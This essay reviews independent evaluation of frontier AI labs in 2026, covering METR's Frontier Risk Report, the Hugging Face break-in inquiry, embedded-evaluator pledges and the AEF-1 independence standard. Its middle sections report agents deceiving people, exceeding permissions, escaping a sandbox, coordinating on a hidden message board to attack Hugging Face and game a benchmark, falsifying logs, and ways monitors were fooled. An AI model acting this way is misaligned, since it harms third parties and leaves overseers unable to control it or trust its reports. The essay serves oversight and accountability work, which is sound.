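Epoch then published a fuller account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access from the start. It also withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI so that it could test the company's models on them. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10 per cent, which shows that it was willing to publish a much less flattering number for a client than the earlier score. The gap does not prove that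 the earlier score was false, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and the test conditions were different.

### The Frontier Risk Report

A test before release cannot show what a lab does with its models internally. METR made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that if a later model showed fewer signs of misbehaviour, it might have become safer or learned to evade the company's monitoring, and that outsiders would need deep access to internal systems to tell which.

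Between February and March 2026, METR assessed risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and in May it published its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models.

METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also collected incidents from system cards, its own tests and what the companies told it privately. It analyzed what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

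METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to become substantially more plausible within months.

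METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of bad behaviour, but its quality varied. At Anthropic, a METR researcher playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

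Most of these findings are uncomfortable for the companies, but the project's terms help explain why they volunteered. METR gave each company a private report and let it approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a page about METR's posts on the aggregator backlist. The companies had no editorial control over the rest. A company could also withdraw without METR naming it, and METR has acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the design.

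Because companies could withdraw without being named, a reader can't tell whether a fifth company joined the project, disliked its private report and left. If the worst performers are the most likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look somewhat safer than it is. But without this rule, a nervous company might not have joined at all, and the project would have had no evidence from it.

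Control over evidence creates a milder version of the same problem. METR could base its conclusions on everything it had seen, but readers can check them only against the evidence the companies released. METR's summary also doesn't rank the four companies, so the one with the weakest monitoring faces few consequences.

METR thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than testing one model at its launch. A regular schedule also makes delay less useful to a company, because the assessment isn't tied to a launch date. METR carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026.

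### The Hugging Face inquiry

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test of whether an invited evaluator can publish damaging findings. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when hundreds of them escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July and asked METR and Redwood to study what the agents had done.

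A three-person team, two from METR and one from Redwood under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The team found that the agents already had a way to produce the benchmark's answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Most press accounts had assumed that the agents wanted the answers.

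The agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but this very rarely stopped them. Some developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. The team found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, and all of these entries appeared to be small tests.

The team had a great deal of evidence, but OpenAI supplied almost all of it:

| Subject | What the team had | What it lacked |
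|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Messages sent by other routes, probably a small minority |
| The agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts, with raw reasoning | A little under 10 per cent of the agents' activity on the board |
| The models | GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without cybersecurity filters | The internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
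| OpenAI's systems | Extra datasets on request | Direct access |
| OpenAI's staff | Conversations with nine researchers | A mandate to assess how the company had responded |

OpenAI said it had deactivated the research model and cut off access to it, including for its own researchers. This may have been a wise precaution, but it prevented the team from rerunning the model under different conditions to find out what had caused the behaviour.

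The team could check whether OpenAI had held back transcripts. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that its transcripts covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An earlier set contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The original plan allowed only two days, but the team noted the limits of this data in its drafts, and OpenAI twice invited it back to see more.

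The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice was awkward because Sol agents had taken part in the attack. The team found that Sol's analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents being studied, and in one case did not state clearly that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The team saw no sign that Sol had lied but couldn't rule it out.

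OpenAI also decided the inquiry's scope. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions, including one it had added about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May and their later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

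On 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The team at OpenAI could not do either for the main model.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 raw extracts of the agents' reasoning, though the team's private report had more than 100, and it removed details of how the research model was trained. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. This is useful because readers at least learn whether something important is missing.

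The team also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, METR explains that it did not want to discourage companies from bringing in outside investigators, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction. METR thus acknowledges that dependence on a lab's goodwill can affect the wording of a report, though it stands by its substantive claims. It says it made no such changes to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

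OpenAI let the team publish alarming findings about its agents, but it had already admitted the break-in and described the message board in a public talk on 5 August, so it had much less left to hide. The most embarrassing facts about the company itself appeared in OpenAI's own report, released the same day. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the attack until about a week after it happened, and that its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the tests. METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate these failures or to check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they did not see before publication.

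The inquiry therefore shows that an invited evaluator can publish damaging findings about a model's behaviour, at least after the lab has admitted the incident. It doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator found serious negligence the lab had not admitted.

OpenAI does not seem to have punished METR for the report. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September. In October METR published the results of three more weeks of work with Redwood, during which they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

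### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, released on 18 November 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to find out how often companies ignore published findings about their models. The paper, by Stephen Casper and three others, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

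Most of the findings called for no action. The authors classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of these met the criteria for a significant risk. The authors then searched for public evidence that the company had responded with a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and had explicitly credited the finding.

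The paper found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. It found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 per cent figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because it counts a company as not responding if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. Some companies may well prefer a quiet fix, since a public one draws attention to the flaw. The sample also includes academic work that the labs never invited, so the figure does not measure how they treat evaluators like METR. Casper has a position in this debate and also argued for deeper outside access in earlier papers, but the method is open enough for others to repeat.

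Even so, the result is bad for the current system, because the public can't credit a company for a fix that nobody can see. The study also compares evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as transport, drugs and finance, and recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the fixes. A lab can choose to attach such a response to a voluntary evaluation. In October 2025, for instance, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's risk testing of the open-weight gpt-oss models, along with what OpenAI had done about them.

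### Is limited access worth the price?

Critics of voluntary access think it makes evaluators too careful, because a lab can decline to invite them again. The lab also gets good publicity from an outside evaluation, whatever its terms. Some readers of the Hugging Face report said an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation sets the questions and can redact the answers.

A related objection is that even a bold evaluator has no power. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) praises OpenAI and other companies for allowing tests before release, but says such testing is limited if the companies have no obligation to listen. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, adds that METR, Apollo and the US government's CAISI lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. Charnock and colleagues say the same of outside evaluators in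 general.

METR says a limited arrangement produces evidence the public would not otherwise have. It called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation an excellent step forward and said it was useful to try out methods of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that outside evaluations provide additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

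METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that METR has not become timid. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it found weak reasoning in several places. It also argued that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed bad behaviour because the model could detect that it was being tested. METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The criticism didn't end the relationship, as METR has since published three more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

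This evidence is limited because outsiders see only what METR chose to publish. That makes the footnote in the Hugging Face report more informative than the published disagreements. It confirms the critics' suspicion about tone and emphasis, but it doesn't show that METR has ever suppressed an important conclusion.

METR's record suggests that evaluators who refused the labs' terms would be left with open-weight models. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists, 12 were partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and tested open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR didn't need anyone's approval to publish those three, but it could not have learned from them how a lab monitors its agents or which incidents a lab has not disclosed.

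The evaluators are therefore probably right to accept limited access for now, as long as they publish the terms. But their reply is a much weaker defence of the terms themselves. For example, a lab could give up its right to block conclusions about risk and still protect its trade secrets by redacting technical details.

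## Evaluators inside the companies, and the rules for their independence

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier labs promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies on an ongoing basis, with roughly the access of an employee, rather than giving them a few weeks with a nearly finished model. METR and Redwood had done something similar at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, but only for six days. Embedded evaluators would rely less on what a lab chose to send them, but they would work in the lab's offices and on its computers, under an agreement that the lab could end.

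### What tests of a finished model miss

Labs have usually given outside testers a model's final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses some of the most severe risks. A lab may use a model internally long before selling it, and in that time a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs and how staff respond to a warning, so the same model could be much riskier at one lab than at another. A model may also notice that someone is testing it, and its good behaviour may then not carry over to ordinary use.

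In the Hugging Face attack, for example, most of the agents ran on an internal research model. Even perfect tests of every model OpenAI sold would not have covered that model.

Apollo Research's remedy is a training-run assessment, in which outsiders would examine intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at training tasks, the reward signals, the fine-tuning data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a model cheats on coding tasks halfway through training, and its written reasoning describes the cheating. The developer penalises the cheating, and the descriptions stop. The final checkpoint may look the same whether the model stopped cheating or learned to hide it. An evaluator with the earlier checkpoints can compare the model before and after the penalty, and so has a much better chance of telling which happened. Apollo intends to sell or supply these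 assessments, so it has an interest in their becoming standard, but the argument for them doesn't depend on who carries them out.

### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive made the first pledge on the weekend of 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable.

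Amodei proposed that each company embed evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The plan depends on the evaluators because without them nobody could check whether a company had slowed down as promised. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access" and would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators whatever its competitors did.

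Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Elon Musk also welcomed the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to list its shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

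On 29 September, President Trump and six AI firms, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

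In the accord, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could keep that pledge by hiring one firm for one narrow audit, which makes it much looser than the standard of employee-like access that Amodei and Altman had set two weeks earlier.

### The Forum's five conditions

Evaluators had already published their own terms by then. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, cites public statements by Amodei, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It asks all frontier companies to embed evaluators on at least these conditions:

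1. **Independence.** The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and pays it nothing that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest.
2. **Several evaluators.** The company embeds more than one organisation, across a range of important risks, and lets them explain publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
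3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact text only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company cannot punish an evaluator for unflattering conclusions. This includes reasonable protection from lawsuits and funding that would survive a critical report.
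5. **Access.** Evaluators see the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organisations that were likely to be embedded in the labs, such as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. These signatories had an obvious interest in the idea being adopted, but they also knew first-hand which terms cause trouble. The limits proposed in the letter apply to evaluators' own finances as well as to the labs' powers.

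### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for three of them, and Transluce published its own.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers |
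| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second study, of monitoring, is agreed in outline | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
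| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | The models' internal workings |

Apollo Research has made the largest known commitment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, more than 25 times the staff time of the Hugging Face inquiry. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability.

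OpenAI clearly has enough evaluators to meet the Forum's condition about using several, but they cover a narrow range of risks. All four study alignment, monitoring or safeguards inside the company, and none seems to have been asked about biological weapons or cyberattacks by users. Each also studies a different subject, so two of them will rarely test the same claim and publicly disagree.

#### Money and control

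Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment. OpenAI covers the computing, the devices and some desk space. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab needs such checks before it lets outsiders see its unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use its power of approval to keep out a well-qualified critic.

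Goodfire meets the condition least well. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. It's hard to describe a company that supplies OpenAI with debugging tools as an independent check on OpenAI, even if it was evidently willing to turn down a takeover.

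#### What the evaluators can publish

Apollo Research's publication terms with OpenAI are better than those METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could block some conclusions about risk. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and their ability to check them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the deal.

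Apollo faces a further restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. If, for example, an engineer told an evaluator that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week in October, Apollo couldn't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It would have to either confirm the claim independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs, or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation that it is correct. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

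The rule has a decent justification, since employees can be wrong and a stray remark shouldn't become a published finding. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of information that embedding evaluators was supposed to make available. If OpenAI refused to attest to a claim, readers would learn about the refusal but probably not what the claim was.

Transluce's terms are more restrictive in two ways. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a phrase broad enough to cover nearly everything Transluce will see. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a short list of reasons. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If it found that such a model behaved like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, it couldn't publish that finding.

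Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints directly to the committee. This comes close to the direct line to the board described in the Forum's letter. It is valuable because the foundation controls the company, but it replaces public scrutiny with the judgment of a few directors.

#### Protection from retaliation

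Transluce receives no fee, so OpenAI can't punish it by withholding payment. But Transluce's published terms contain no promise about lawsuits, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any extra access that Transluce requests during the pilot. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the results, which gives OpenAI a little more reason to grant the requests.

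The Forum's letter protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, and events at OpenAI suggest that this is a serious gap. In October the company fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical point of contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the norms of the time when dealing with outsiders, and that those norms were unwritten or changing. They warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. This is one side's account of a disputed dismissal, but employees who have read it may well tell embedded evaluators as little as possible, even if the agreement allows them to say more.

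### Did OpenAI keep its promise of employee-like access?

OpenAI did not deliver what Altman had pledged. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and Apollo describes "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and the value of their work, and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He adds that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

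The most obvious difference is contact with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots," she said. She added that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

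OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Korbak was unpersuaded and called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

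There is a reasonable case for narrow access, and evaluators make part of it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, as auditors do in other industries. An evaluator with a definite claim to test knows which records it needs, and readers can tell whether it succeeded. A team with unrestricted access might spend four months reading documents and end with only an impression. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same point.

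A claim-based assessment is good at finding out whether a lab's assurances are true but poor at finding problems the lab has not thought of. For example, nobody had made a claim about secret message boards before OpenAI's agents started using them. Chance conversations and ordinary internal messages are likely to reveal more of these problems than another dataset would. Apollo's four claims are fairly broad, though, and checking that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" could uncover some unexpected problems. Korbak's distinction between employee-level access and "being hired to do a specific job" still seems right, and OpenAI has hired good people on the second basis.

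### Anthropic's version

Anthropic has stayed closer to its pledge, as far as the public terms show. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

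Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and give the public "reasoned conclusions" instead. The public then has to trust the evaluator, because it can't inspect the evidence itself.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found a significant effect, and NPR reports that the findings worried people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. It is encouraging that METR could publish this two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares. But it is a weak test of METR's freedom, because a finding that Claude greatly speeds up Anthropic's work would also please many investors. Publishing a report that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules would be a stronger test.

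Anthropic's deal with Accenture raises more doubts about independence. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack and test models, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year.

Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably pass that test, since a firm of its size would easily survive losing one client, while a small nonprofit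 with the same contract would not. The Forum's ban on other significant business is a bigger problem for Accenture, which earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. If much of that work uses Claude, Accenture would have a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

Other critics doubted the plan even with METR in the role. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection is the hardest to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can end its evaluator's access for any reason. METR could then only tell the public that it had lost access.

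Amodei has since proposed a law that would partly deal with this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five elements of possible legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. If a law required labs to have evaluators, a company that dismissed one would at least need to find another, though much would depend on who could choose the replacement.

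Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord but had apparently not announced any embedded evaluators by early December. For their models, the enthusiasm in September has so far produced little that outsiders can use.

### AEF-1 and the objections to it

None of these programmes has a binding rule on who counts as independent. The closest thing to such a rule is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Under AEF-1, evaluators fill in a checklist about their access, their freedom to publish and their ties to the developer, so that readers can compare evaluations. The Forum's letter cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce will fill in the checklist for its OpenAI pilot.

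The standard has two main provisions on conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist includes specific questions to identify these conflicts, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

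In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these questions leave large gaps. People involved in the Forum had pointed him to AEF-1 in response to his first essay. He tells a story about a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and founds an evaluator with money from one of the company's investors. While the man is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report, hoping to get the job or at least another invitation. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this.

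The general duty in section 2.4 still covers any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, so an honest evaluator would have to disclose the job offer, the sister and probably the investor. The Forum could fairly reply that Bak-Coleman's villain breaks the standard. But people are bad at recognising their own conflicts, and a checklist helps them remember ones they might overlook under a general duty to be honest.

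#### Old jobs and new offers

Bak-Coleman is most convincing on employment. The checklist question is in the present tense, so it misses someone who recently left the company or finished consulting for it, or who is waiting for an offer. Academic journals routinely ask about the recent past. PNAS, for instance, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

He also gives real cases. One contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others, had recently left OpenAI, and this was not noted on the report's AEF-1 checklist. A co-author of a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor on that model's system card. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, although the form was correct that nobody on the team was employed there.

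The last case is less damning than it sounds, because METR disclosed it in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, even though the checklist did not cover it. Still, under the reasonable-outsider test in METR's conflict policy, the job talks would probably count as a serious conflict if the person had much influence on the conclusions. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they would not have needed to if METR had taken the person off the project.

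Adding a period of two or four years and a question about job talks would easily close this gap. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors already have a heading for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. If the cool-off periods work as they do elsewhere, by making people wait before moving between evaluator and lab, OpenAI's rules on this point may be stricter than the evaluators' own standard.

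#### Competitors and relatives

Section 2.2 bars the company being evaluated from controlling the evaluator but does not mention that company's rivals. Under the wording Bak-Coleman quotes, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching that section, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake OpenAI held. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

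Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI appointed Goodfire as an embedded assessor 19 months later. Bak-Coleman notes that the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. If it does hold shares, a company backed by Anthropic is now inspecting the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI evidently did not mind, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the stake. Adding "or a direct competitor" to section 2.2 would cover cases where a competitor actually controls the assessor. A minority stake probably needs only disclosure.

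His objection about family, friends and colleagues is harder to turn into a rule. AI safety is a small field, and METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges, who quotes the passage, credits METR with candour but thinks it understates the problem. A form covering every friendship would produce pages of names of little use to readers, but a question about partners, relatives and housemates who work for the developer, or hold a lot of its shares, would be short enough to answer.

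#### Future invitations and donors' shares

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop the hope of future access from shaping a current report. He is right, but better drafting of AEF-1 would not help much, because every evaluator would have to admit that it wants future access. The November agreements make this incentive unusually clear. Transluce expects broader and deeper access in early 2027, after OpenAI has seen what Transluce wrote about the first six weeks. METR has already acknowledged that wanting to keep companies willing to cooperate affected its wording in the Hugging Face report.

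Disclosure does not remove this pressure. An agreement that fixed several rounds of access in advance would reduce it, and so would a law that took the choice of evaluator away from the lab. Even the Forum's condition on retaliation names only lawsuits and funding as examples. A lab could decline to renew a pilot without suing anyone or cutting funding, and could say it wanted a different evaluator's perspective.

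The remaining objection is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Neither section 2.2 nor the Forum's letter would prevent this, since a donor who owns Anthropic shares is separate from the company. A fairly simple rule would help: evaluators could ask any funder that supplies more than, say, a tenth of their income whether it holds shares in the developer or its rivals, and publish the answer or the refusal. Pooled funds would struggle to answer for all their contributors, but readers would then know that the source of the money was unclear.

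Bak-Coleman's complaints about the document's form are weaker. He compares AEF-1's roughly 19 pages with a conflict-of-interest policy for medical journals of about one page, but AEF-1 also covers access and publication, which a journal has no need to regulate. He makes a stronger point when he says that its 39 references are nearly all about AI and omit a large literature on conflicts of interest. Medicine has for years had standard solutions to several of the gaps he found.

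### How the rules compare with those for financial auditors

Financial auditors are paid by the companies they audit, and investors still rely on their reports, so payment by a lab need not make an evaluator unreliable. But American auditors of listed companies work under detailed rules, many of which Congress tightened in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed.

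| Subject | AEF-1 | American rules for auditors of listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Control by the client | The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | The client pays, but independent directors on its audit committee hire and oversee the auditor |
| Current job with the client | The evaluator must say whether staff have one | Forbidden |
| Talks about a job | No specific question | The auditor must report them and leave the audit until they end |
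| Past job with the client | No specific question | A former employee may not audit any period in which they worked there |
| A brother or sister | No specific question | A conflict if they hold a key accounting job at the client or own more than 5 per cent of its shares |
| Enforcement | Evaluators adopt the standard voluntarily | A public oversight board inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them |

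The audit rules mostly forbid conflicts of interest where AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose them. They would have required the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic to leave the project. The two sets of rules differ less on relatives than Bak-Coleman's story suggests, because a sister's small shareholding would not automatically disqualify an auditor either.

Gyges argues that METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably have to recuse themselves if the law treated them as auditors, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered conflicted. In 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission made Ernst & Young pay $9.3 million over two audits in which its partners had become too close to clients, in one case romantically. A strict rule of this kind would leave AI companies with few evaluators who understood their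 models, because the people with the right skills have often worked, studied or lived together. That is a reason to train more evaluators, and perhaps to allow some disclosed ties until there are enough evaluators.

Some evaluators are already stricter than auditors about money. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, and Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. But auditors can demand much more from the companies they examine. A listed company must have an auditor, may not mislead it, and has to tell investors when it changes auditors. An auditor can cause a crisis for a client by refusing to approve its accounts, while an AI evaluator who refuses to endorse a safety claim can publish a critical report, after redactions, but relies on others to act on it.

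A lab's money therefore seems to threaten an evaluator's independence less than the lab's freedom to choose the evaluator, set the scope of the work and end the arrangement without consequences. A fee from Anthropic to Accenture would matter less if independent directors chose the firm, a regulator inspected its work and Anthropic could not operate without the firm's report. An unpaid evaluator such as Transluce can still lose its work at OpenAI next year.

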